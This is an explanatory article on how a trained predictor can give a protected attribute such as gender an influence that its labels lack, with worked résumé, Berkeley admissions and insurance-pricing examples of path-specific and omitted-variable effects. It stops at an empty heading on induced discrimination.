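# Introduced effects in trained predictors: how a model gives a protected attribute an influence that its training labels lack

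## Labels, predictions and the routes by which gender can reach them

Suppose that reviewers score résumés, giving mathematics and statistics degrees the same credit but giving women lower scores for being women. A model trained to imitate those scores, and given the degree but not the gender, will score statistics graduates lower than mathematics graduates if a larger share of them are women. Gender then affects the model's score through the choice of degree, although it had no effect on the reviewers' scores by that route. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, named this a path-specific introduced effect, or introduced effect for short.

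### Training on labels

In supervised learning, a developer collects examples that each consist of features and a label. The features are the model's inputs, such as the degree on a résumé. The label is the recorded outcome or human score that the model should predict. Training then adjusts the model to bring its predictions close to the labels. The loss defines closeness by assigning a penalty to each combination of label and prediction, and training aims to minimize the average penalty. Papers usually write Y for the label and Ŷ ("Y-hat") for the prediction.

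Squared loss is the square of the error, (Y − Ŷ)². Zero-one loss applies to yes/no answers and is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. The choice between them changes the result even on identical data. Suppose 100 applicants have the same features, and 70 of them passed a test (Y = 1) while 30 failed it (Y = 0). Because their features are the same, the model has to give them all the same output. The average squared loss is 0.30 for an output of 1, 0.25 for an output of 0.5, and 0.21 for an output of 0.7, which is the minimum. Under zero-one loss, the best output is "pass" for everyone, which is wrong for 30 applicants, while "fail" would be wrong for 70.

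The 0.7 is no accident of the numbers. For people with features x, the expected squared loss of an output c splits into two terms:

E((Y − c)² | x) = Var(Y | x) + (E(Y | x) − c)²

The variance term measures how much labels differ among people with the same features, and it does not depend on c. The other term is zero only when c equals the average label of those people. The best predictor under squared loss, meaning the function of the available features with the lowest expected loss, therefore outputs the conditional average E(Y | x). A flexible enough model approaches this predictor as its training data grow. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for models that output probabilities, has the same best predictor for yes/no labels. Both losses belong to the class that Ashurst and colleagues call P-admissible.

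The average covers everyone with the same features, and those people may have other things in common. Their labels may be high because of a feature or because of something correlated with it, and the average and the model are the same in either case.

### Causal graphs and interventions

Telling those cases apart requires a causal model. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, with no loops. The graph represents a set of equations, one per variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the graph. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that the real assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow only permits one.

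In the résumé case, A is gender, D is degree, Y is the reviewers' score and Ŷ is the model's score. Gender is the protected attribute, a characteristic that decisions should not depend on. The arrows are A → D, D → Y, A → Y and D → Ŷ. Degree is a mediator because gender influences it and it may influence the score. Gender reaches the reviewers' score by a direct route, A → Y, and an indirect one, A → D → Y. It reaches the model's score only by A → D → Ŷ, because the model does not receive gender. Whether a route is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If reviewers in fact responded to coding experience, which more of the men had, adding a node for it would make the direct route indirect.

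An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation alone. Y(a) is the score a person would get if an intervention set A to a, which can differ greatly from the scores of people who already have A = a. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives an example with a cohort of job applicants, half of them men, in which 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a prior conviction. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one; for women the rates are 1% and 5%. In the raw data, the hiring rates are similar, 5.95% for people with convictions and 5.15% for people without, because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man and the employer hires men at higher rates than women with the same conviction status. If convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5% with a conviction and 12.5% without.

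Researchers cannot randomly assign gender to job applicants, and Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) note in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that interventions on gender or race are hard even to conceptualise. They prefer to intervene on stand-ins such as a name, as researchers do when they send out identical résumés under different names. Within a given set of equations, though, switching the gender variable A has an exact meaning, and the definitions below rely only on that meaning.

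### The Berkeley admissions case

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell give the standard example of why routes matter in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). They examined 12,763 applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. At equal rates, it would have admitted about 277 more women. But of the 85 departments they could test, only four had a statistically significant shortfall of women, while six had a significant shortfall of men.

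The explanation was that the departments that attracted many women tended to admit a smaller share of all applicants. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women would have been admitted at the overall rate of the department each had applied to, and found that the university had admitted 60 more than that.

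Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in their textbook *Statistics*, print the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

| Department | Share of women admitted | Share of men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
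| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

The graph has the same shape as the reviewers' half of the résumé graph, with one direct route (gender → admission) and one through department choice (gender → department → admission). Most people judge these routes differently. A committee discriminates against women if it marks them down for being women, but not obviously if it turns away most applicants of either sex because its department is crowded. Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a resolving variable here, meaning that gender influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory.

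Accepting the department route as fair is a judgement from outside the data. Bickel and colleagues thought that socialisation and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields, so a critic could call that route unfair too, but blame someone other than the admissions committees. The judgement also depends on the setting. In an example from Nabi and Shpitser, a physical fitness test may be a proper requirement for a construction job but not for an accounting job, although the causal graph is the same.

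### Path-specific effects

Measuring the direct route is conceptually easy, since one can hold the department fixed and switch the gender. The department route is harder because holding a variable fixed cannot block gender → admission while leaving gender → department → admission open. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) solves this by fixing the inputs to particular equations and letting the variables themselves change. A path-specific effect is the average change in an outcome when the attribute switches along chosen routes and keeps its baseline value along all others. For the department route, with men as the baseline, it is the average change in men's chance of admission if each man applied to the department he would have chosen as a woman, while the committee still treated him as a man.

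In symbols, let a₀ stand for man and a₁ for woman, and let D(a) be the department a person would choose under gender a. Then Y(a, D(a′)) is the outcome when the committee treats the applicant as having gender a and the department is the one chosen under a′. The two effects are:

Through department: E(Y(a₀, D(a₁))) − E(Y(a₀, D(a₀)))

Direct: E(Y(a₁, D(a₀))) − E(Y(a₀, D(a₀)))

The direct effect is almost a literal translation of a legal test. In 1996, a US appeals court held that the question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different sex, race or age and everything else had been the same.

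Pearl's general definition covers any graph. Pick out the arrows that make up the routes of interest. In every equation, let the inputs that arrive over those arrows respond to the switch, and freeze all other inputs at the values they would have had under a₀. The path-specific effect is the total effect of switching A in this modified model:

PSE(Y) = E(Y, with A switched from a₀ to a₁ along the chosen routes only) − E(Y(a₀))

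If no hidden factor influences any two of gender, department and admission, the effect through department reduces to quantities that anyone can read off a table. It is the sum, over departments d, of E(Y | a₀, d) × (P(d | a₁) − P(d | a₀)). That means taking the men's admission rates and weighting them by the women's choices of department. For the six Berkeley departments this gives about 30.3%, against the men's actual 44.5%, so the effect through department is about −14 percentage points. The direct effect weights the women's admission rates by the men's choices. That gives about 51.5%, a direct effect of +7 points in women's favour. (The no-hidden-factor assumption is a strong one. Mathematical preparation, for instance, might affect both where people apply and whether they get in.)

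These two numbers do not add up to the overall gap, which is itself about −14 points. The women's largest advantage is in department A, where many men and few women applied, so it counts heavily when departments are weighted by the men's choices and hardly at all in the actual totals. Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect in linear models, but they need not in general, so subtracting one effect from the overall gap can give the wrong value for the other.

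### Total variation

The overall gap has a name of its own. Total variation, a measure that Ashurst and colleagues take from Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, is the difference between two groups' average outcomes:

TV(Y) = E(Y | A = a₁) − E(Y | A = a₀)

Women's admission rate was about 9 points lower than men's across the whole Berkeley campus and about 14 points lower in the six largest departments. Plečko and Bareinboim, who use the case as a running example, give the gap as 14 points, which matches the six departments rather than the campus.

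Computing total variation requires no causal graph, but the result combines all the routes. It can also include association that the attribute does not cause. Plečko and Bareinboim cite recidivism predictions from Broward County, Florida, which classed non-white defendants as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white ones. Some of that difference might come from race being associated with age in the data, though race does not cause age. If the attribute has no causes in the graph and shares no hidden causes with the outcome, total variation equals the total causal effect. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) cover this case in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*.

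Probability theorists also use "total variation" for a distance between two probability distributions, equal to the largest difference in the probabilities that the two assign to any one event. For a yes/no outcome, this distance is the size of the gap between the groups' rates. For scores, the shared name can mislead because the two measures can differ. If everyone in one group scores 5, while half of the other group scores 4 and half scores 6, the averages are equal, so total variation in the fairness sense is zero, but the distance between the distributions is 1, the highest possible value.

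### From judging routes to comparing them

By 2017 several groups had built fairness methods that sorted routes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In a loan example, Zhang and colleagues classed race → loan as direct discrimination, race → zip code → loan as indirect discrimination (redlining), and race → income → loan as explainable, since a lender has reason to refuse people with low incomes. Their method reported discrimination when the effect along a forbidden route exceeded a threshold, such as 5 percentage points, and then altered the training data to remove it. Nabi and Shpitser set bounds on the effect along forbidden routes, looked for the probability distribution closest to the observed one that met those bounds, and made their predictions from that "fair world". Kilbertus and colleagues proposed two defaults. The sceptical default is to reject every route from the attribute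 unless a resolving variable blocks it, and the benevolent default is to accept every route unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name.

In each of these schemes a route gets its verdict from what the variables on it mean. If degree is a reasonable thing for reviewers to consider, it is tempting to pass A → D → Ŷ as fair as well. Ashurst and colleagues objected that the route into the model can carry an effect that its counterpart in the data does not. Research on object recognition had already looked at classifiers that amplify the biases in their labels, but as a matter of overall association between attribute and output. The 2022 paper made the comparison one route at a time:

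Introduced effect = |PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|

Both terms use matching routes, A → D → Ŷ for the model's scores and A → D → Y for the reviewers'. A positive result means that gender influences the model's scores through degree more than it influenced the reviewers'.

Pearl once suggested that the indirect effect of sex on hiring could be used to predict the sex preferences that would remain if the law stopped employers from learning applicants' sex. This assumes that employers would go on weighing qualifications as they did before. A model fitted to old scores with gender withheld, under squared loss, instead outputs the average score of the people who hold each degree. That average includes whatever the reviewers added or took away for gender, so the model does not reproduce how the reviewers weighed degrees.

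## A worked example: a résumé score that marks down a degree taken mostly by women

Ashurst and colleagues illustrate the problem using two degrees, mathematics and statistics. Reviewers give each degree 5 points, then add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women, so every man gets a label of 6 and every woman a label of 4, whatever they studied. Men make up 80% of the mathematics graduates and 20% of the statistics graduates. The model receives each applicant's degree but not their gender, and training minimizes squared loss.

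We also need to assume that equal numbers of men and women apply, which Ashurst and colleagues do not state. With 100 of each, 80 men and 20 women took mathematics, and 20 men and 80 women took statistics.

### The model's scores

Under squared loss, the best predictor gives each degree the average label of the people who hold it:

Mathematics: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6

Statistics: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

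Each score is the 5 points for the degree plus the average gender adjustment among its graduates, which is +0.6 in mathematics and −0.6 in statistics. The model cannot separate the two parts because it fits a single score for each degree and has no information about the graduates' gender.

A model that gave both degrees a score of 5 would be off by 1 for everyone, so its average squared loss in training would be 1. With scores of 5.6 and 4.4, the average loss is lower, at 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 2.56 = 0.64. More data would not close the gap between the degrees, since the scores are already the exact averages.

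### The effect through degree

The model's average score is 0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 5.36 for men and 0.2 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 4.64 for women, a difference of −0.72. Gender affects the score only through degree, and no hidden factor in the example influences both gender and degree, so the whole difference is the effect of gender through degree.

Pearl offers a concrete reading of an indirect effect in hiring: it is the change in men's results if men trained until, as a group, they had the same qualifications as women. Here, that means moving 60 of the 100 men from mathematics to statistics. Each of the 60 would lose 1.2 points from the model, which makes 72 points in all, or 0.72 per man. The reviewers would go on giving every one of them a 6. The formula for the effect through a mediator gives the same answers, with men as the baseline:

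On the predictions: 5.6 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 4.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.72

On the labels: 6 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0

The introduced effect is the difference in size, 0.72 − 0 = 0.72.

This number depends on the two degrees having equal numbers of graduates. If mathematics had twice as many graduates as statistics, with the same 80:20 splits, the model would still score the degrees 5.6 and 4.4. But 89% of men and 33% of women would have taken mathematics, a slightly smaller difference than before, so the introduced effect would be about 0.67.

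The gender split within each degree matters more. If each degree had as many women as men, the model would score both degrees at 5 and the introduced effect would be zero. If all the mathematicians were men and all the statisticians were women, the model would score mathematics at 6 and statistics at 4, reproducing the reviewers' entire 2-point penalty through degree.

### The formal definition

In its general form, the definition that Ashurst and colleagues give covers any causal graph with a protected attribute and a numerical label and prediction. It takes a set of arrows, P, that make up routes from A to Y and from A to Ŷ, and compares the path-specific effects along them:

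PSIE_P = |PSE_P(Ŷ)| − |PSE_P(Y)|

If P contains all the directed paths that pass through a variable X on the way to Y or Ŷ, the introduced effect along P is called the introduced effect via X. In the example, X is the degree D, and P consists of A → D, D → Y and D → Ŷ.

The subtraction changes the result when reviewers have a real preference between the degrees. Suppose they gave mathematics 5.5 and statistics 4.5, and adjusted for gender as before. The effect through degree on the labels would be −0.6. The model would score the degrees 6.1 and 3.9, and the effect on its predictions would be −1.32. The introduced effect would still be 0.72, because the other 0.6 comes from the reviewers' own preference for mathematics. This calculation requires P to include matching routes to the labels and to Ŷ. If P included only the route to Ŷ, there would be nothing to subtract, and the whole 1.32 would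 count as introduced.

The definition compares absolute values, so it can miss a reversal in the direction of an effect. Suppose the reviewers preferred statistics, giving it 5.3 and mathematics 4.7. The effect through degree on the labels would be +0.36, in women's favour. The model would score statistics 4.7 and mathematics 5.3, and the effect on its predictions would be −0.36. The introduced effect would be zero because the two effects are equal in size, even though the model would have turned an advantage for women into a disadvantage.

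The choice of baseline can matter too. In the original example, the introduced effect is 0.72 with either men or women as the baseline, because the reviewers treat the degrees alike for both. But suppose they gave only women an extra point for mathematics. The model would then score mathematics 5.8, and the size of the effect through degree on its predictions would be 0.84. On the labels, that effect would be zero with men as the baseline, since a man's degree makes no difference to his label, and 0.6 with women as the baseline. The introduced effect would therefore be 0.84 with men as the baseline and 0.24 with women.

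Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) later proposed a test that detects the reversal. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, they observed that earlier path-specific methods required the effect along a discriminatory route to be zero but put no condition on acceptable routes, meaning those covered by business necessity. Business necessity is the legal idea that an employer may use a characteristic that matters for the job even if it is associated with a protected attribute. Under their test, the effect on the prediction along an acceptable route should equal the effect on the outcome, including its sign. The swapped degrees fail because the two effects have opposite signs, −0.36 and +0.36.

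Plečko and Bareinboim's condition is also stricter than a ban on introduced effects, since it rules out effects smaller than those in the reviewers' scores. If reviewers had good reason to prefer mathematics, a model that gave everyone a 5 would fail their condition but pass the ban, because its introduced effect would be negative. In the original example, the choice of definition makes no difference, because the reviewers' scores carry no effect through degree. Plečko and Bareinboim would therefore require the model's effect through degree to be zero whether or not degree is acceptable to consider.

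*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) restated the equality for a single route and adapted it to attributes such as age, which can take too many values for pairwise comparison to be practical. It compares rates of change instead. At each arrow along the route, a small change in the cause, with the other direct causes fixed, should change the average of the next variable by the same amount in the prediction model as in the data.

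Degree is not continuous, but a similar check of each arrow shows where the résumé model goes wrong. The arrow from gender to degree is the same for the reviewers and the model, because the model uses the applicants' actual degrees. The error is in the arrow from degree to score. Changing the degree from mathematics to statistics, with gender fixed, leaves the reviewers' score unchanged but lowers the model's score by 1.2.

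### What the labels lack

The model exactly reproduces the reviewers' average scores, 5.6 for mathematics graduates and 4.4 for statistics graduates, so one might object that it has introduced no effect.

The objection is right that degree and label are associated in the data, but degree has no effect on the label there. Statistics graduates have lower labels because more of them are women and the reviewers mark women down. In the graph, the association runs along D ← A → Y, where gender influences the degree and, separately, the label. Within each gender, graduates of the two degrees have the same average label, 6 for men and 4 for women.

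The model computes its score from the degree, so the association becomes an effect in the model. Ashurst and colleagues describe the route through degree as partially reproducing the spurious route, only partially because degree predicts gender imperfectly. In general, how much of the spurious route a feature reproduces depends on how closely it tracks the missing variable.

An experiment on a single résumé would distinguish the two. Changing only the degree, from mathematics to statistics, lowers the model's score by 1.2 and leaves the reviewers' score the same. Changing only the gender, from man to woman, lowers the reviewers' score by 2 and leaves the model's score the same.

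An auditor who tried only the gender swap would conclude that the reviewers were biased and the model was not. The model would also pass a legal test that covers only direct influence, because gender does not directly affect its score.

### Who gains and who loses

Whether the model treats someone better or worse depends on whether we compare its score with the reviewers' label or with the fair score of 5 that they would have given without the gender adjustment.

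| Group | Applicants | Reviewers' label | Model's score | Model minus label | Model minus fair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, mathematics | 80 | 6 | 5.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Men, statistics | 20 | 6 | 4.4 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Women, mathematics | 20 | 4 | 5.6 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Women, statistics | 80 | 4 | 4.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| All men | 100 | 6 | 5.36 | −0.64 | +0.36 |
| All women | 100 | 4 | 4.64 | +0.64 | −0.36 |

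The model scores every woman above her biased label and every man below his. The gap between the group averages falls from 2 points to 0.72, which is one reason the introduced effect is easy to overlook. A developer who wanted only to improve on the reviewers could reasonably call the smaller gap progress.

The reviewers scored all 100 women 1 point below the fair score. The model scores the 80 women with statistics degrees 0.6 points below it and the 20 with mathematics degrees 0.6 points above it. The model still scores women 0.36 points too low on average, and the only women it scores too low are those with degrees in statistics, the field where most graduates are women.

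The model also marks down men who studied statistics. Their scores fall 1.6 points below their labels, the largest drop of any group, and end up 0.6 below the fair score. The reviewers penalized women, but the model penalizes people whose degree is taken mostly by women, including these men. It marks up women who studied mathematics because most people with that degree are men.

If the employer interviews the 100 applicants with the highest scores, using the reviewers' labels would give every interview to a man. Using the model's scores would give the interviews to the 100 mathematics graduates, 20 of whom are women. No woman with a statistics degree would get an interview under either ranking. With fair scores, all 200 applicants would tie, and a lottery would give women about half the interviews.

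### Fair labels, same result

Ashurst and colleagues change one part of the example to show that a model can be unfair even when the reviewers are fair. The reviewers, who were biased before, now ignore gender and respond to coding experience, which matters for the job and which more of the men have. In the graph, A → coding experience → Y replaces the direct arrow A → Y. The model still receives only the degree.

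They give no figures for this version, so suppose that reviewers add 1 point for applicants who can code and subtract 1 for those who cannot. Suppose also that 75% of the men and 25% of the women can code, and that within each gender the rate is the same in both degrees. The labels are now fair, in the sense that each applicant gets what their skills deserve. The average label is 5.5 for men and 4.5 for women, and the best predictor gives:

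Mathematics: 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3

Statistics: 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 4.7

The model again marks statistics down. Moving men into the women's degrees would lower their average model score by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It would not change their labels, because changing degrees would not affect whether they can code. The introduced effect is therefore 0.36. This is half the earlier figure because coding experience separates men from women less completely than the reviewers' bias did. If all of the men and none of the women could code, the effect would be 0.72 again.

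Some individual scores look odd. Of the 80 women with statistics degrees, 20 can code and deserve a 6, but the model gives them 4.7. Of the 80 men with mathematics degrees, 20 cannot code and deserve a 4, but the model gives them 5.3.

Some such errors are inevitable when a model lacks a relevant fact, and an employer might defend the scores on that ground. The degree does carry information about a skill the employer needs, since 65% of the mathematics graduates in these figures can code and only 35% of the statistics graduates can. But it helps to predict coding only because it helps to predict gender. In both degrees, 75% of the men and 25% of the women can code, so the degree carries no information about coding among men or among women. An employer who marked women down because fewer of them can code would be making the same inference, without the step from degree to gender.

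That is why Ashurst and colleagues say that degree acts as a harmful proxy for gender here, although it looks like an ordinary qualification. Kilbertus and colleagues had defined discrimination by proxy but gave no way to identify proxies. An introduced effect is one sign that a variable is acting as a proxy.

The defence would be stronger if mathematics courses taught more coding than statistics courses did. Degree would then influence coding experience, and through it the reviewers' scores, so the labels would also contain an effect of gender through degree. Under the definition, only the part of the model's effect that exceeds the effect in the labels would count as introduced.

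## How the influence of a missing variable moves onto its correlates

The résumé model scored each degree by averaging over the men and women who hold it. The same thing happens with any features, attribute and labels. Under squared loss, the best predictor outputs the average label of people with features d, and that average is a weighted sum over the values of the attribute:

E(Y | d) = Σₐ E(Y | d, a) × P(a | d)

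For mathematics graduates, this is 6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.6. E(Y | d, a) is what the best predictor would output if it also received the applicant's gender, and P(a | d) is the probability of each gender given the features. A model that doesn't receive gender therefore produces the same scores as a procedure that estimates the probability of each gender from the résumé and uses those probabilities to weight the average of the men's and women's scores. Training does not estimate anyone's gender, though. The probabilities enter because 80% of the mathematics graduates in the data are men, so men's labels make up 80% of the average.

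If men and women with the same features have the same average label, the weights make no difference and leaving gender out is harmless. In the résumé example, leaving it out is also harmless if every degree has the same share of women.

### How much of the gap comes back through the features

Suppose that gender shifts the average label by an amount g whatever the applicant's features, and that the features have no effect of their own. Write p(d) for the share of women among people with features d, and m for the men's average label. The best predictor is then

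Ŷ = m + g × p(d)

With m = 6 and g = −2, this gives 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics, as before. In this simple case, the model's score is just a rescaled estimate of the probability that the applicant is a woman.

If no hidden factor influences both gender and the features, the effect of gender through the features is the difference between women's and men's average predictions. That is g times the difference between the average of p(d) among women and its average among men. Let π be the overall share of women. Women hold each set of features in proportion to p(d), so their average is E(p²)/π. Men hold them in proportion to 1 − p(d), so theirs is (π − E(p²))/(1 − π). Subtracting gives

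E(p²)/π − (π − E(p²))/(1 − π) = (E(p²) − π²) / (π(1 − π))

The numerator is the variance of p(d), since p(d) averages π. The denominator is the variance of gender itself, coded as 1 for women and 0 for men. So:

Effect through the features = g × Var(p(d)) / Var(A)

The ratio is the share of the attribute's variance that the features predict, and it ranges from 0 if they carry no information about the attribute to 1 if they determine it completely. In the degree example, p(d) is 0.2 for half the applicants and 0.8 for the other half, so its variance is 0.09. Gender's variance is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.36 and the effect is −2 × 0.36 = −0.72. In the version where mathematics has twice as many graduates as statistics, the ratio is one third, which gives the 0.67 found earlier.

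The table shows what happens with two degrees of equal size as their graduates become more segregated by gender.

| Majority gender's share of each degree | Mathematics score | Statistics score | Share of gender's variance predicted | Size of effect through degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 5.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 2 |

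The gender split determines both how far apart the model scores the two degrees and how differently men and women are spread across them. A weak association therefore has little effect by itself. With a 60:40 split, for example, the effect would be only 0.08 points.

But weak associations add up. Suppose the résumé lists further features that, like the degree, each split men and women 80:20, and that are unrelated to one another within each gender. Two such features predict 53% of gender's variance, five predict 81%, and ten predict 95%. With ten, the effect through the features is 1.90 of the original 2 points. Real features overlap more than these, so the share of variance predicted would usually climb more slowly. Adding features can't lower it, because the best estimate of gender from a longer list is at least as good as the best from a shorter one.

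With many features, a combination can act as a proxy even if no single feature looks suspicious. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson therefore look for proxies among parts of a model's behaviour, which may combine several inputs. In the simple case above, the proxy is p(d), which is the entire model.

Adding features can also solve the problem if they include the variable that the labels depend on. In the fair version of the résumé example, reviewers responded to coding experience. Once the model receives coding experience, men and women with the same features have the same average label, so g is zero and it no longer matters how well the features predict gender. When the reviewers respond to gender itself, no list of legitimate qualifications makes g zero, and a longer list only brings the model closer to the reviewers' full penalty.

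### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians have long known the linear version of this as omitted-variable bias. Suppose the labels follow

Y = α + βD + γA + error

and an analyst fits a regression of Y on D alone. The coefficient on D will not be β but

β + γδ

where δ is the slope from a regression of A on D, meaning the change in the average of A that goes with a one-unit change in D. The omitted variable's influence, γ, moves onto D in proportion to how well D predicts the omitted variable.

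In the résumé example, D is 1 for statistics and 0 for mathematics, and A is 1 for women. The reviewers have no preference between degrees, so β = 0, and their gender adjustment makes γ = −2. The share of women is 0.6 higher in statistics, so δ = 0.6. The coefficient on degree is therefore 0 + (−2 × 0.6) = −1.2, which equals 4.4 − 5.6. Multiplying this coefficient by the effect of gender on degree, which is also 0.6, gives the effect of gender through degree, again −0.72. With a single feature, the product of δ and the effect of the attribute on the feature is the squared correlation between the two, which is the simplest form of the variance share from the last section.

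The omitted variable can also be something other than the protected attribute, such as coding experience. In the fair version of the example, reviewers add 2 points for coding experience, and the share of applicants who can code is 0.3 lower in statistics. When the model omits coding experience, the coefficient on degree is 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, which matches the difference between the scores of 5.3 and 4.7.

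The coefficient β + γδ is a biased estimate of a degree's effect on a score, but it is the correct coefficient for predicting the labels accurately. Replacing it with β would raise the average loss, as a score of 5 for both degrees did. So a developer who checks the model on fresh data from the same reviewers will see no sign of a problem.

Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, work through a loan example in which the feature, education, has a real effect of its own. A hypothetical bank has records of 1,000 borrowers from two groups. At each level of education, members of the disadvantaged group default 10 percentage points more often. This group makes up 75% of the borrowers with little education and 25% of those with more.

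| Predicted chance of default | Low education | High education | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with group: disadvantaged group | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Model with group: other group | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Model without group: everyone | 47.5% | 12.5% | 35 points |

Within either group, education makes a difference of 30 points. Dropping the group from the model widens this to 35, an increase that the omitted-variable formula gives as 10 points × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5 points. The extra 5 points reflect the correlation between education and group membership, not an effect of education itself. The model now treats borrowers with the same education identically, which many people would call fair, but Johnson and colleagues point out that the burden falls disproportionately on the disadvantaged group, since its members are the majority of the less educated. The features predict about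 24% of the variance in group membership, so about 2.4 points of the 10-point gap between otherwise similar borrowers return through education.

### Profiling the unemployed

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, applied this reasoning to models that assign prices or eligibility. Rules in many settings forbid race, gender and age as inputs, but people disagree about variables that correlate with them, such as zip codes and credit scores. Pope and Sydnor were concerned with the proxy effect, the γδ part of a contested variable's coefficient. Banning the variable removes the proxy effect, but it also removes β, the part that reflects what the variable itself predicts. They proposed a way to remove only the proxy effect, discussed later with the other remedies.

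They illustrated it with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system. Under this US programme, states use statistical models to predict which claimants are likely to use up their unemployment benefits, and refer them to services that help them find work. A model that omits race but includes a variable such as the claimant's location can overstate how predictive location is among people of the same race.

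Their approach also gives a simple test for a suspected proxy, which is to fit the regression with and without the protected attribute and see whether the proxy's coefficient shifts. The size of the shift is γδ. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, describe how US regulators have used the same comparison. The Federal Trade Commission used it in 2007 to investigate whether credit-based insurance scores acted as proxies for race and neighbourhood income in predicting car insurance claims. Colorado's insurance regulator included it in a 2023 draft rule for life insurers, without mentioning omitted-variable bias.

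The test's result depends on which outcome the two regressions use. In the résumé example, regressing the reviewers' scores on degree gives a coefficient of −1.2, and adding gender moves it to 0, which exposes the proxy. Regressing the model's scores on degree also gives −1.2, but adding gender changes nothing, because the model's score depends on degree alone. An auditor who has all of the model's inputs but only its outputs as the outcome would find no shift, however large the introduced effect. The Federal Trade Commission's version used claims, which are the labels in this setting, while Colorado's draft used approvals and premiums, which are outputs.

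### Insurance prices that leave out gender or race

The inference formula has had the most attention in insurance, because the law often forbids insurers to use an attribute that predicts claims. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, cite a European Union directive that bars gender as a rating factor and a Colorado law against unfair discrimination by race, sex and other characteristics. An insurer can respond by dropping the attribute and charging the expected claims of people with the same remaining features, which actuaries call the unawareness price. Zhang, Liu and Shi write this price as the sum at the start of this section, weighted by the probability of each gender given the customer's other features. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, describe the indirect discrimination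 in such prices as "implicit learning" of protected characteristics from unprotected ones.

*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) simulates a policyholder's loss as half of a riskiness score, plus a quarter of a gender variable, plus noise. Among customers of the same gender, raising the score from 1 to 3 raises the expected loss by 1. Suppose the gender variable is 1 for men and 0 for women, and men are 20% of the customers with a score of 1 and 80% of those with a score of 3. The price without gender is then 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 at the lower score and 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 at the higher one. The difference is 1.15 rather than 1 because the price also rises with the share of men at each score. A woman with a score of 3 therefore pays 1.7, although her expected loss is 1.5.

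Claims records, unlike the biased reviewers, may be perfectly accurate. The problem is closer to the résumé example with fair labels. The gap between men and women is real, and the price reintroduces it for individuals through features that don't cause it. Not every price that omits gender has this problem. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives a case in which the permitted features fully determine the distribution of claims. Gender then adds no information, so the prices with and without it are the same, however strongly gender and the features are associated.

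Insurers' pricing models are mostly private, so outside evidence comes from the prices they quote. Huang and Hooker applied the two-regression test to quotes from 34 car insurers across 923 Illinois zip codes, using data that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. All the quotes were for the same driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. For each insurer, they regressed premiums on a state measure of claims costs in the area, with and without an indicator for zip codes where at least half the residents were not white.

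Adding the indicator produced a statistically significant change in the coefficient on area risk for all 34 insurers. For 16 of them the change exceeded 10%, Huang and Hooker's threshold for practical importance, and the largest was 22.2%. Under the standard formula for the margin of error, none of the changes would have been significant. That formula treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices, so it overstated the margin of error about twelvefold.

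These figures show that area risk and racial composition overlap in explaining what people pay. The test used prices, so it doesn't show that the insurers' models picked up an effect of race from claims data. If the insurers did not use race, the shift must come from other things that influence their prices, vary with racial composition and are missing from the regressions, such as each company's own pricing territories. Huang and Hooker treat the results as an illustration of the method, since the data cover one driver profile and combine 2017 premiums with claims costs from 2012 to 2014.

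### Induced discrimination

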